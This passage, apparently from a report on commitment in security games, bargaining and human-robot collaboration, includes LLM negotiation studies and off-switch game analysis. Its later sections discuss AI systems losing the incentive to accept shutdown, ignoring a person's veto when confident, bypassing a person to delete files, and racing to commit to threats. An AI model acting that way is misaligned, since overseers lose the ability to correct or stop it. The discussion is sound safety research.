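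All of these calculations assume an attacker who never makes mistakes. In the first two-target example, mistakes can't hurt the defender, because the two sides' interests are directly opposed. In the second version, an attacker who is nearly indifferent and picks at random will hit the second target half the time, which raises the defender's average loss from 0.33 to 6.83. Bulinski and colleagues found that this fragility is normal for mixed commitments.

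Pita, Jain and colleagues (2010), in *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games*, propose a method called COBRA that makes two allowances for human attackers. First, it assumes that people may choose any target whose expected payoff is within some margin ε of the best, and it prepares for whichever of these is worst for the defender. Second, it assumes that people who have seen little of a patrol tend to think every option equally likely. If the defender chooses option i with probability x_i, out of n options, people act as if that probability were

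$$x_i'=\frac{\alpha}{n}+(1-\alpha)\,x_i,$$

where α is 1 for someone who has seen nothing and falls towards 0 as they learn.

In the first two-target example, suppose α is 1/2. If the defender guards the first target 83% of the time, the attacker will believe the figure is 67%. If the defender stays just below 83%, the attacker still chooses the first target and gets only about 1.67. But this works only while the attacker remains unaware of the true odds. An attacker who knows them will choose the second target and get 4.17, which is worse for the defender than the 3.33 it could have guaranteed.

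Pita and colleagues tested the method with a computer game based on LAX, in which three pirates guarded treasure behind eight doors. In all, 218 people played 2,960 games. Before choosing a door, each player saw either 0, 5 or 20 rounds of the pirates' positions or the exact odds for every door. The players in the main experiment were engineering students, who earned about $13 on average.

With one set of payoffs, the standard method used in ARMOR predicted that the defender would average 0.39 against players who knew the exact odds. The defender averaged −2.19, and only 5 of 40 players chose a door as good for the defender as predicted. One version of COBRA, which assumed that people would partly misjudge the odds even after seeing them, predicted −0.30. The defender averaged −0.33, and 38 of 40 players chose as expected. Pita and colleagues suggest that complicated odds may be hard for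 people to reason about.

With another set of payoffs, the standard method did significantly better than every alternative, including COBRA, when players knew the odds. A new version of COBRA later scored slightly higher than the standard method (−1.35 versus −1.50), but the researchers chose its α after the first version had lost. They had also designed three of the four sets of payoffs so that small mistakes by the attacker would hurt the defender. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the standard method can fail badly against people, but it isn't good evidence that the method does so at a typical airport.

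Another approach is to predict how often people will make each mistake. Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013), in *Improving Resource Allocation Strategies Against Human Adversaries in Security Games*, also drop the assumption of a perfectly rational attacker. A common replacement is quantal response, which the economists Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995. The attacker chooses target i with probability

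$$q_i=\frac{e^{\lambda U_a(i)}}{\sum_j e^{\lambda U_a(j)}},$$

where U_a(i) is the attacker's expected payoff from that target. When λ is 0, the choice is random. As λ grows, the attacker comes closer to always choosing the best target, and expensive mistakes become rare sooner than cheap ones.

The next table gives the defender's average loss under these models in the second two-target example, where the defender loses 1 or 20.

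| Chance of guarding the first target | Perfect attacker | Worst choice within 2.5 of the best | Quantal response, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.66 | 0.34 | 13.20 | 6.45 |
| 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 1.12 |
| 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

The best schedule against a perfect attacker is by far the worst against the other two attackers. Moving the guard to the second target most of the time lowers the defender's payoff by about 0.3 if the attacker is perfect, but raises it by nearly 6 if the attacker follows the quantal-response model.

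Estimating λ requires data on how people choose, and attacks are too rare to supply much. Parks that record a thousand snares a year are better placed to fit a model than an airport that has never been attacked. COBRA doesn't use λ, but the defender still has to choose ε and α. Pita, John and colleagues later developed another alternative to modelling human decisions in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*.

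### Language models as attackers and defenders

Recent theory replaces one or both players with a language model. Zhu (2025), in *LLM-Stackelberg Games*, uses the example of a fraudulent email written for a particular person. The attacker is the leader because the recipient decides how to respond after receiving the message. Each side chooses the instructions that guide its language model's reasoning, and those instructions determine how likely each message or response is.

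The leader in Zhu's model may not know how the recipient's model works, so it forms a conjecture about how the recipient will respond to each message. In equilibrium, the leader gives the best instructions for its conjecture, and that conjecture is the closest to the recipient's behaviour among those the leader can consider. A leader with a poor set of possible conjectures can therefore be wrong about the recipient even in equilibrium.

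This differs from a patrol game in what the follower sees. Someone planning an attack on an airport may know the odds of guards being in each place but not where they are today, while the recipient of an email sees the message but usually doesn't know the odds of receiving a different one. The sender therefore can't hide which message was drawn, and hiding the draw is the main reason to randomise a patrol. The defender is also a follower in this game, so it can't protect itself by committing to odds unless it first sets a rule for handling messages, such as checking some of them at random through another channel.

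*Game Theory Meets LLM and Agentic AI* (2025) develops both simultaneous and Stackelberg versions of such games for computer security more generally. These frameworks specify what equilibrium would mean for language models, but how close a given model comes to it has to be tested. The defender's choice of schedule depends on the result. A schedule like the one in the last row of the table above suits a language model that attacks almost at random, while the schedule in the first row suits one that calculates well.

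### Attackers who learn quickly

An attacker that adapts quickly mostly strengthens the case for committing. A defender who rarely changes its odds, like the operator of a spam filter that stays in place for months, is already the leader in practice, so it should choose odds that still work well once the attacker has learned them. Taylor and colleagues make a similar point about ARMOR, which has been covered by local television, newspapers and a national magazine. Its schedule is designed for an attacker who studies it, so publicity shouldn't weaken it.

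A more capable attacker can be easier to defend against. In the second two-target example, the defender loses 0.34 to an attacker who reliably finds the better target and 6.45 to one who often picks the worse target. When interests are directly opposed, a fast learner does remove the defender's gains from people's mistakes, but it can't push the defender below the payoff the defender had guaranteed itself.

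A defender that instead kept moving its guards to the sites of the latest attacks would be the follower. Attackers could then stage minor attacks in one place to draw guards away from another, much as followers can feign preferences to mislead a leader that is learning about them. A patrol system that retrains on recent incidents could have this weakness even if its designers think of it as a leader.

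Speed can also help an attacker hit several targets at once, which is when the Stackelberg and Nash strategies most often differ. The defender then has to judge how likely the attacker is to be watching. An attacker that can observe constantly and with little effort is more likely to be watching, which again favours the Stackelberg strategy.

Committing to odds stops working if the attacker is fast enough to see the day's draw and act on it before the guards move. In the first two-target example, let s be the chance that the attacker knows where the guard is. If the guard is at the first target with probability c, where c is at least 2/3, the attacker expects

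$$s(10-5c)+(1-s)\,5c=10s+5c(1-2s).$$

When s is below 1/2, this is smallest at c = 2/3, so the original odds are still best. When s is above 1/2, the defender does best with c = 1, which means always guarding the more valuable target and accepting a loss of 5.

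## First offers and binding demands in negotiation

A buyer who opens with $16,000 for a house has gone first but has not committed, because the buyer can offer $17,000 if the seller refuses. The opening offer may still influence the price through anchoring, people's tendency to judge later numbers against the first one they hear. With a binding demand, the buyer cannot pay more than $16,000 and the seller knows it, so the seller has to accept or lose the sale. Only the binding demand makes the buyer a Stackelberg leader.

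### How to make a demand stick

*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) gives the classic account of binding demands. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to the buyer, and the seller knows this. The buyer gains nothing by saying that $16,000 is the limit, because paying $18,000 would still leave the buyer better off than walking away. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party to forfeit $5,000 if the price goes above $16,000. At $16,001, the house and the forfeit would together cost $21,001, more than the house is worth to the buyer. Once the seller has seen the bet, the seller can get no more than $16,000.

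The seller's one way out is to offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet and threaten to sell at $16,000 otherwise, which would leave the third party with nothing. Schelling therefore recommends betting with someone who is hard to reach, or with so many people that nobody could buy them all off. An AI agent has the same weakness if its owner can change its instructions, because the other side will try to negotiate with the owner instead.

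A negotiator can also commit to a demand by staking its reputation on it. A union that deals with many factories can say that conceding at one would weaken it at all the others. This works only if outsiders can see both the demand and the final deal. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports that Walmart has used AI agents from the company Pactum to negotiate with thousands of suppliers. An agent with that many counterparties has a lot to gain from a reputation for firmness, but it can't build one if every contract is confidential.

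### Sending an agent who cannot concede

Delegation is another of Schelling's methods. A board that won't meet again for months may authorize its buying agent to pay no more than $16,000. An agent can also have stronger reasons to be tough than the person it represents. A driver who threatens to sue after an accident may be bluffing, but an insurance company has to carry out such threats to be believed in the next case. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, cite a 2001 experiment by Chaim Fershtman and Uri Gneezy in which sending a delegate benefited whichever side did it, as long as the other side could see the delegate's incentives.

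Software seems well suited to making binding demands, since an owner can write a limit into an agent's instructions and then leave it unchanged. But the agent has to obey the limit, and the other side has to be able to check it. A seller who reads "I am not authorised to go higher" in a chat window can't tell a real limit from a bluff.

Liang and Xu's experiment provides some evidence on obedience. They had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba negotiate supply contracts with each other. The seller makes a product for 30 a unit and the buyer resells it for 60. They have ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a payment. Only the buyer knows whether demand will average 40 or 80 units. Liang and Xu prompted every agent to reject any contract that would lose it money.

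In the main set of 2,160 negotiations, each model bargained with a copy of itself. The three strongest models never agreed to a contract that lost either side money. The three middle-tier models agreed to such contracts 0.6% of the time and the three weakest 19.2%, with GPT-4o-mini at 36.2%. Most of these failures look like calculation errors. In 109 of 138 cases, the buyer agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn. It had to work out that limit from uncertain demand, and a plain price cap would be easier to follow.

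These agents did not face an opponent determined to talk them out of their instructions. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026) cites a 2024 study in which people gained an advantage over language models through persistence and manipulative prompts. If a persistent opponent can get a model to abandon its limit, that limit is not a commitment, even if the model keeps to it in ordinary bargaining.

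A firm can also make its agent more patient than the firm itself, which resembles Schelling's use of the insurer. Liang and Xu gave each agent a patience level, the fraction of its payoff that remains after each round of delay, and told both agents both levels. Buyers got 70.9% of the joint profit when their level was 0.9 and the seller's was 0.4, and 40.2% when the levels were reversed. Patience accounted for 90% of the variation in buyers' shares that the experimental design could explain, though that was only about 15% of all the variation.

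Models sometimes did better when their instructions misstated how much delay cost their firm. When delay cost the seller's firm 30% a round, seven of the nine models earned more as sellers if their instructions put the cost at 10%. Buyers were less predictable. When delay cost the buyer's firm 10% a round, five of the nine models did better if their instructions made them less patient than the true cost warranted, perhaps partly because they settled sooner.

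Announced patience is the closest thing to a commitment in this experiment, because the other side knows it and the agent can't change it. But Liang and Xu guaranteed that the announced figures were true. A real supplier would have to take the firm's word, and the firm has reason to exaggerate its patience. Liang and Xu also held the other side's setting fixed when they looked for the best setting, so they did not test what happens if both firms exaggerate.

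### When both sides try to bind themselves

If the buyer and the seller can both make binding demands, their demands may be incompatible. Schelling imagines people negotiating by letter, where a demand becomes final as soon as its writer signs it. Each may sign before the other's letter arrives, and then there is no sale. In 1982 the economist Vincent Crawford modelled this risk for negotiators who can't be sure their attempts at commitment will hold.

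Take a simplified version in which two parties have to split 100. Each may try to bind itself to a demand for 80, and an attempt holds with probability q. If both attempts hold, there is no deal and both get nothing. If only one holds, the split is 80/20 in that party's favour, and if neither does, they split evenly. A party that tries, against a rival who also tries, can expect

$$q^2\cdot 0+q(1-q)\cdot 80+(1-q)q\cdot 20+(1-q)^2\cdot 50=50(1-q^2).$$

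If it refrains, it gets 20 when the rival's attempt holds and 50 otherwise, an average of 50 − 30q. Trying is therefore better whenever q is below 0.6. If the rival refrains, trying is always better because it gives an average of 50 + 30q instead of 50.

| Chance an attempt holds | Both try | Try alone | Refrain while the rival tries | Chance of no deal if both try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 45.5 | 59 | 41 | 9% |
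| 0.5 | 37.5 | 65 | 35 | 25% |
| 0.8 | 18 | 74 | 26 | 64% |

When the probability q that an attempt to commit succeeds is below 0.6, the parties face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by trying to commit regardless of what the other does, yet both would get 50 if neither tried. Above 0.6, the game becomes chicken, where each party wants to try only if the other doesn't. One party then has a reason to give way, but the game doesn't determine which. If the parties can't coordinate and both randomise, each tries with probability 0.6/q in equilibrium. The talks then fail 36% of the time and each party expects 32, for any q above 0.6.

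As commitments become more reliable, up to q = 0.6, both parties keep trying to commit and breakdowns become more common. Above 0.6, a party that expects its rival to try should back off, much as one driver should brake when two cars both mean to go first. More reliable commitments therefore don't steadily improve or worsen bargaining.

Whether to try also depends on the size of the demand. If each party tries for D instead of 80, and the rival is trying, then trying is better than refraining when q is below (D − 50)/50. This threshold is 0.2 for a demand of 60 and 1 for a demand of 100. It rises because larger demands leave less for the side that gives in, which makes giving in less attractive.

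People seem to fall into this trap less easily than the model suggests. Chlaß and Miettinen had pairs of people divide 12 euros. One person proposed a split, and if the other rejected it, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. In one version, the responder could first make an irrevocable demand that the proposer would see. A selfish responder should demand 10 euros, because the proposer would get 2 euros either way. Responders instead asked for about half, or slightly more.

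In another version, both people could bind themselves at the same time. The proposer gains nothing by committing, since waiting lets them adjust to the responder's demand. Proposers committed anyway, and they too asked for about half. After some practice, almost every pair reached a deal, while pairs who played without binding demands still failed to reach one fairly often. Being able to commit seems to have helped people coordinate on an even split.

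Demands always held in Chlaß and Miettinen's experiment, so it doesn't cover the range in which the model predicts that both sides will try to commit. They also cite a 2024 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which responders' commitments did not depend on whether they would learn about the proposer's commitment. If people often ignore that information, a norm of asking for half may protect them more than any calculation of risk does.

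Theory doesn't always predict breakdowns either. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* describes an earlier result that conflicting attempts at commitment may be unavoidable when the parties can try to bind themselves only before the talks and can't be sure the attempt will work. Dutta's *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* instead makes the penalty for conceding depend on what each side has demanded. In that model, the parties agree at once if they know each other well enough to renegotiate any plan that is bad for both.

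### Commitment races between AI agents

In a 2019 post called *The Commitment Races Problem*, the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argued that advanced AI agents could enter a faster and more dangerous version of this contest. In a game like chicken, the agent that binds itself first does best if the other finds out and responds sensibly. Once an agent learns of its rival's commitment, or predicts it by working out how the rival thinks, its best response is to give way. Each agent therefore has a reason to bind itself before it learns much about the other, and perhaps before it has thought through what it is committing to. Two agents that do this could end up bound to incompatible demands, or to threats that neither wants to carry out.

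Schelling had already noticed that ignorance can be an advantage. A negotiator who can't receive messages can't be deterred by the other side's demand, so the other side has to hold back. But this only works if the other side knows its messages aren't getting through. If it doesn't, it will commit to its own demand and there will be no deal.

Committing hastily can also lose a deal that both sides wanted. An agent that knows nothing about its rival may demand 80 from someone who would never accept less than 30. An agent could instead adopt a policy of refusing demands designed to exploit agents that give in. Rivals who know about the policy gain nothing by making such demands. However, the policy is itself a commitment, and two agents may disagree about which demands are exploitative.

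Conditional commitments are a more constructive reply. In the game above, suppose each party's demand reads: "An even split if your binding demand contains this same clause, and otherwise 80 for me." When both demands hold, the parties now get 50 each instead of nothing, and each expects 50 overall, whatever q is. Neither party can gain by dropping the clause. A party that simply demands 80 expects 50(1 − q²), because its demand clashes with the other's whenever both hold, and a party that makes no demand still expects 50 − 30q.

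Moshe Tennenholtz described a general form of this idea in 2004. In what he called a program equilibrium, each player submits a computer program that can read the other's code before it acts. AI agents might be able to do something similar, which people generally can't, but each would need to confirm that the code it read was the code the other was running. The parties' fallback clauses also have to match. If each party's clause gives itself 60, their demands are incompatible again, and they are now competing over the fallback terms.

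In 2021, Caspar Oesterheld and Conitzer proposed the safe Pareto improvement, a change that leaves nobody worse off however the agents would have bargained. It doesn't require the parties to agree on what is fair. The owners let their agents bargain as they otherwise would, but agree to replace the worst outcome with a milder one. In the example, if both agents hold to their demands, they could get 10 each instead of nothing. The agents must still bargain as though this outcome were worth nothing, so that they don't become more aggressive.

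That last condition is hard to enforce. Suppose q is 0.7 and the rival tries. Trying then yields 25.5 and refraining yields 29, so a party should back off. If the party counts the extra 10, trying yields 30.4 and it no longer backs off. Each owner is therefore tempted to let its own agent count the milder outcome, and would need a way to check that the other owner hasn't done the same.

Kokotajlo's argument applies to agents that can bind themselves and prove it. The language models that Shi and colleagues tested often broke their announcements, so they would have had trouble entering a commitment race. This offers limited reassurance, because developers have good commercial reasons to build agents that can make credible promises.

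### What an ordinary first offer is worth

An offer that its maker can revise may still bring an advantage if delay is costly. Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model has two parties take turns proposing how to split a sum. Let δ₁ and δ₂ be their patience levels, and let x₁ and x₂ be the share each one keeps when it is the one proposing. A party that turns down an offer gets to propose in the next round, so the current proposer has to offer it what that chance is worth today:

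$$x_1=1-\delta_2x_2,\qquad x_2=1-\delta_1x_1,\qquad\text{so}\qquad x_1=\frac{1-\delta_2}{1-\delta_1\delta_2}.$$

If two sides take turns making offers, and each values a deal one round later at 90% of the same deal now, whoever proposes first gets 52.6% of the total. The advantage comes from the other side's reluctance to wait, and it shrinks to zero as both sides approach perfect patience.

Liang and Xu's agents also took turns, and each side opened half the time. Under Rubinstein's formula, opening would raise the buyer's share by about 8 percentage points, averaged over the four pairs of patience levels they used. In the experiment, buyers got 54.1% of the joint profit when they opened and 52.8% when the seller did. The formula is only a rough guide because it assumes that neither side has private information, but the models evidently gained very little from going first. They also pulled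 results towards an even split, much as people did in the experiments with binding demands.

The choice of model mattered far more. When the strongest model from each company bargained with the other two, Gemini 3 Pro got 66.7% of the joint profit as a buyer, while Qwen3-Max got 27.3% as a seller. Gemini typically opened by claiming 82% to 92% for itself, and Qwen tended to answer with its costs plus a margin. This fits with anchoring, but the two models differ in many other ways. All 1,440 of these negotiations ended in a deal, so no pair of agents held to incompatible demands as though they were binding.

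*MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) tested anchoring more directly with a benchmark called AgoraBench. Language models bargained over a camera, and the researchers varied who made the first offer and at what price. These are the average prices, in dollars, that three older Gemini models paid as buyers.

| Buyer | Seller opens at 550 | Seller opens at 520 | Buyer opens |
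|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 444.6 | 432.1 | 422.6 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 470.2 | 455.4 | 434.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 481.4 | 476.0 | 485.6 |

When the seller's opening price fell by $30, the final price fell by $5 to $15, as anchoring predicts. The evidence on who should make the first offer is weaker. Oh and colleagues see a possible advantage for buyers who go first, but Gemini 1.5 Flash paid more when it went first than in either of the other cases.

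Nothing bound these buyers to their offers. In one of the benchmark's negotiations, a GPT-4o-mini buyer offered $480, lowered its offer to $475 and then $450, and went back to $480. A seller who saw this would have no reason to treat any of the buyer's offers as final.

Going first doesn't seem to help much in group decisions either. In *NomicLaw*, Hota and Jokinen (2025) had groups of language models propose rules for legal dilemmas and vote on them over five rounds. The first-round proposer's rule won in 12% of runs with ten different models and 25% of runs with five copies of one model, compared with about 10% and 20% expected by chance. These differences are too small to mean much with only 24 runs of the mixed groups and 40 of the uniform ones. Every agent also proposed a rule in every round, so it isn't clear what made one of them the first proposer. Agents could change their proposals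 each round, so the study tested at most the effect of order, not of binding commitment.

### Sellers that answer first

Speed had a much larger effect in a simulated market. In *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), AI assistants shopped for customers while other agents answered for restaurants and contractors. The assistants chose the first proposal they received between 60% and 100% of the time and almost never chose the third. The paper describes this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for response speed over quality, but in the mildest case, GPT-4.1 picked the first contractor to reply 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time, a ratio of 4.5.

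These ratios compare how often assistants accepted first and third proposals. They don't directly compare a quick, poor offer with a slow, good one, so they don't fully support the phrase "over quality". A seller that answers quickly wins because the assistant stops looking. The seller hasn't committed to anything, since it could send a better proposal a minute later.

In another part of the study, customers' total benefit fell by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4 and by 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning when a search returned 100 businesses instead of three. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the assistants contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted early proposals from them. Accepting the first offer can't be the whole explanation, because customers' benefit fell by only 4.3% with GPT-4o, which took the first proposal every time in some conditions.

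A marketplace could remove the reward for speed by holding all proposals until a deadline and showing them together. The same study suggests that this would work with the better models. When given a list of three identical businesses, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each position about equally often, but the small Qwen3-4B model picked the third business 57% to 67% of the time.

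### Bargaining with people

An AI agent that makes a binding demand of people also risks rejection, because people sometimes turn down money. Chlaß and Miettinen note that people in ultimatum games are very likely to reject an offer of 20% or less. An agent that demands 80 out of 100 does better on average than with an even split only if people accept more than 62.5% of the time. Followers in Huck and colleagues' market experiments also punished greedy leaders.

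Existing studies of people bargaining with language models suggest that the models, if anything, concede too easily. Yang and Nyarko cite a 2026 study by Qian and colleagues in which models conceded on trades where a person would have held out. Liang and Xu describe work by Chen and Huang in which language models acting as suppliers to human retailers bargained reliably only when told the lowest profit they should accept.

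People may also be reluctant to hand over the power to commit. In another study that Yang and Nyarko cite, more than 200 people could use AI as an adviser or let it negotiate for them. They preferred the adviser, which left them in control, but got better results when the AI negotiated. An adviser can't commit its user to a demand, because the user can ignore it. None of this work shows how people respond to an AI agent that makes a demand and provably can't change it.

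### A mediator who proposes to both sides

A neutral mediator can sometimes spare the parties from deciding who goes first. Yang and Nyarko tested GPT-4.1 as a mediator in an experiment where pairs of people negotiated the sale of a web domain over text chat. In half of the study, the pair's own agreement was final. In the other half, GPT-4.1 interviewed each person privately after they had agreed, then proposed a revised deal that replaced the original only if both accepted it.

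Both people accepted the proposal in 65 of 75 pairs. Participants who had the mediator rated their satisfaction with the final agreement at 5.64 out of 7, compared with 4.90 for those without it, and thought the agreement fairer. The proposals left the price unchanged in 73 of the 75 cases. They added terms on matters such as payment, timing and domain transfer. Few of the original agreements had any such terms.

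The timing gives people a reason to be honest. A buyer with an urgent product launch will hide the deadline while the price is open, because the seller could use it to hold out for more. Once the price is fixed, the buyer can reveal the deadline safely, and the mediator may discover that the seller wants a quick sale too. Yang and Nyarko cite a procurement experiment in which suppliers knew which project location the buyer would value most. When asked before the auction that set the price, 42% recommended it, but 94% of winning suppliers did afterwards.

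Earlier software for improving finished deals was much less successful. In a 2016 study, only 21 of 163 pairs with inefficient agreements ended up with a better one. The pairs had to reopen talks with each other, which again raised the question of who would concede. With the language model as mediator, neither person had to move first, because both responded separately to the same proposal.

Some of the higher satisfaction may have come from the interview itself. People without the mediator had no comparable conversation, and the researchers measured how participants felt about the deal instead of what it was worth to them. The acceptance rate is better evidence that the proposals were useful, though participants lost no money by accepting a few extra terms.

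The mediator also arrived after the two people had bargained over the price, which was the hardest part. Whatever either of them had gained by opening high or refusing to budge stayed in the final deal. A mediator who set the price would need to know the most the buyer would pay and the least the seller would take. Both would have a reason to lie to the mediator about these limits, just as they would to each other.

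## Shared tasks in which people keep the right to override

An AI system and the person it works for usually want the same result, so neither gains much by holding out for a bigger share. They also have less reason to hide their limits than a buyer and a seller, who could use that information against each other. The order of their decisions still matters because it affects whose information they use and whether anyone can catch a mistake before it does damage.

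### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that moves first. It can switch itself off, act without giving the person a chance to stop it, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person can switch it off or let it go ahead. The robot and the person both care only about what the action is worth to the person, but the robot isn't sure what that is.

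Suppose the robot's action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 otherwise. Acting at once yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching off yields 0. If the robot waits and the person always judges correctly, the action goes ahead only when it is worth +10, which yields 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average.

People also make mistakes. If p is the probability that the action is good and e is the chance that the person misjudges it, waiting yields

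$$10p(1-e)-20(1-p)e.$$

With p = 0.6 and e = 0.2, this is 3.2. The next table gives the payoffs for other values of p.

| Chance the action is good | Act at once | Wait, person always right | Wait, person wrong 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −11 | 3 | −0.4 |
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 | 3.2 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 6.8 |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 7.9 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse than acting or switching off if the person always judges correctly. If the person errs 20% of the time, waiting is best only when p is between 1/3 and 8/9. The robot should switch itself off below that range and act above it. It should therefore defer when it is unsure and the person's judgement helps enough to make up for their errors.

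The two kinds of human error reduce the payoff by different amounts. At p = 0.9, waiting for a person who errs 20% of the time yields 2.2 less than waiting for one who never errs. Vetoes of good actions account for 1.8 of that loss, and approvals of bad actions for 0.4. If a person's only errors were approving bad actions, waiting for their decision could never be worse than acting without it, because the robot would have taken those actions anyway.

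The original analysis of human error assumed that the robot's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve and that people make mistakes in one particular pattern. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls these assumptions typically unrealistic and extends the model to any belief and pattern of mistakes. In the extended model, the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

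### Confidence, and what the person can't see

One objection is that the robot's reason to defer disappears as it learns. A robot that has watched someone for years may be almost certain what they want, so the person's veto looks like a mistake. The alignment encyclopedia Arbital calls this the problem of fully updated deference. Ignoring the veto does little harm if the robot's confidence is justified, but its designers may have no way to check that.

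The robot loses far more by wrongly acting than by wrongly waiting. If p really is 0.9, a robot that waits gives up 0.2. If the robot estimates 0.9 but the true figure is 0.6, acting gets it −2, when waiting would have got it 3.2. A designer who suspects that more than about 4% of the robot's 0.9 estimates should have been 0.6 would do better to make it wait every time. This supports a fixed rule about deference over one that the robot works out from its own estimates.

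Ryan Carey made a related objection in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018). If programmers misdescribe what people might value, a system that learns values from people can lose its incentive to obey a shutdown command. Carey argued for systems that would still obey if most of their design were wrong, as long as one small, verified part worked.

The model also assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops this assumption and finds that a system can sometimes do better by bypassing a person, even one who reasons perfectly. For example, suppose an agent is clearing disk space and considers deleting a folder. Only the agent can see whether a backup exists, and only the person knows whether they still need the folder. All four combinations are equally likely.

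| | Person doesn't need the folder | Person needs the folder |
|---|---|---|
| Backup exists | 3 | 1 |
| No backup | 3 | −5 |

If the agent asks every time, a person who needs the folder will refuse, because their expected payoff from saying yes is −2. The average payoff is then 1.5. If the agent deletes backed-up folders without asking and asks only about the others, the average rises to 1.75. The agent could get the same 1.75 and leave every decision to the person if it mentioned any backup when it asked. This works only if the message can carry all the relevant facts. If it can carry only some of them, the best joint plan can have the agent defer less than it would with no communication.

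Asking also takes up the person's time. At p = 0.99, even a perfect judge adds only 0.2 to the robot's payoff from acting, so asking isn't worthwhile if the interruption reduces the payoff by more than that. Someone who has to approve hundreds of requests a day may start approving them all without looking, and then waiting yields the same payoff as acting.

### Carrying a load together

The off-switch game has a single moment of decision, but when a person and a robot move something together, each can continuously correct the other through the force they apply. Suppose it takes 40 newtons to push a table across a room. If the robot supplies 30, the person only has to supply 10. But if the robot pushes the wrong way, the person needs 70 to move the table against it. A robot that supplies only 10 is easier to override, since the person needs 50, but it leaves the person to supply 30 when they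 agree.

A robot can avoid this trade-off by changing its share of the effort during the task. *The role of roles* (Mörtl, Lawitzky and colleagues, 2012) tested this by having people carry a large object around a room with a mobile robot. In one condition, the robot's share was fixed. In two others, the robot pushed more or less strongly towards the goal depending on whether the person's forces matched its plan. The conditions with a changing share did clearly better on objective measures, but participants' ratings did not simply follow performance.

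It may help people to know how the roles change. In *Intention Recognition for Dynamic Role Exchange in Haptic Collaboration*, Kucukyilmaz, Sezgin and Basdogan (2013) had people work with a computer that inferred their intentions from the forces they applied and adjusted how much control each side had. The pairs performed better and used their effort more efficiently than when control was always equal. When visual and vibration cues showed who had control, people became aware of the exchange of control and used it to help with the task. They also believed more strongly that the computer was helping.

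Two people can settle into such roles without talking, but may not do so with a machine. In *Physical Collaboration of Human-Human and Human-Robot Teams* (2008), Reed and Peshkin had pairs turn a shared handle to reach targets. The pairs were faster than individuals, even though the partners considered each other a hindrance, and force recordings showed that they had taken on specialised roles. Reed and Peshkin then secretly replaced one partner with a robot that reproduced human force patterns. Participants thought they were working with a person, but they did not specialise and were no faster than when working alone. Reproducing a human partner's forces is apparently not enough to produce the division of labour.

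*Slaves no longer* (Jarrassé, Sanguineti and Burdet, 2014) reviews both kinds of research and describes a shift from robots that only follow to robots that share control. An earlier framework by Jarrassé, Charalambous and Burdet (2012) derives each party's role from what it minimises, such as its own effort, its partner's effort or the error in the task, so designers don't have to label a robot leader or follower. A robot that minimises only its own effort will leave the work to the person, but it will take on some of the work if it also minimises the person's effort.

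Sometimes the robot has a good reason to lead. In *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks*, Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa (2017) studied a person and a robot who had to agree on which way to turn a table as they carried it. The robot knew which way worked better. It estimated how willing the person was to adapt, guided adaptable people towards the better way, and gave in to the others. Teams performed better than when the robot only adapted to the person, and people trusted the robot no less. The robot's insistence resembles how machines steered people in the cursor experiments, but here the person also benefited.

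People's preferences are less consistent. In Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell's *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (2015), people steered a robotic arm that helped before it was certain which object they wanted. They finished faster and with less input than with a system that waited until it was confident, but their ratings were mixed because some minded losing control. By contrast, Gombolay and colleagues (2015) found that people working with robots on an assembly task preferred to let the robot assign the jobs, which it also did more efficiently. People may care more about controlling a movement than a schedule. But the stakes were low in both experiments, so neither is good evidence of how much control people would give up in a hospital or on a building site.

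### Leading outsiders while following a principal

An agent can follow its principal, the person or firm it acts for, and still lead in its dealings with everyone else. A purchasing agent can refuse to pay more than $16,000 for a house while obeying every instruction from the buyer, but the seller knows the buyer can change those instructions.

Suppose the seller would accept as little as $14,000, and the house is worth $20,000 to the buyer. Accepting $16,000 gives the seller a gain of $2,000. If the seller refuses and the buyer then raises the limit to $18,000, the seller gains $4,000. The seller should refuse if the chance of a raise is above 50%. It probably is, because once the deal at $16,000 is lost, the buyer would still gain $2,000 by paying $18,000.

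When an agent is buying something, the right to stop it undermines its demands less than the right to redirect it. If the buyer can only cancel the purchase, the seller gains nothing by provoking a cancellation, so the agent's demand remains credible. This holds only if the buyer can't cancel and immediately send another agent with a higher limit. By contrast, a passenger's stop button does weaken a car's claim to go first at an intersection, because stopping gives the other driver exactly what they want.

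A limited right to redirect can also leave most of a commitment intact. In the row and column game from the start of this report, suppose the row player's agent commits to b, but its principal can switch it to a in an emergency. If emergencies occur 5% of the time, the column player expects 0.95 from d and 0.05 from c, so it still chooses d. But the principal gains a point by switching whenever the column player has chosen d, so it will be tempted to declare false emergencies. The column player would need someone else, such as an auditor or a court, to decide what counts as an emergency.

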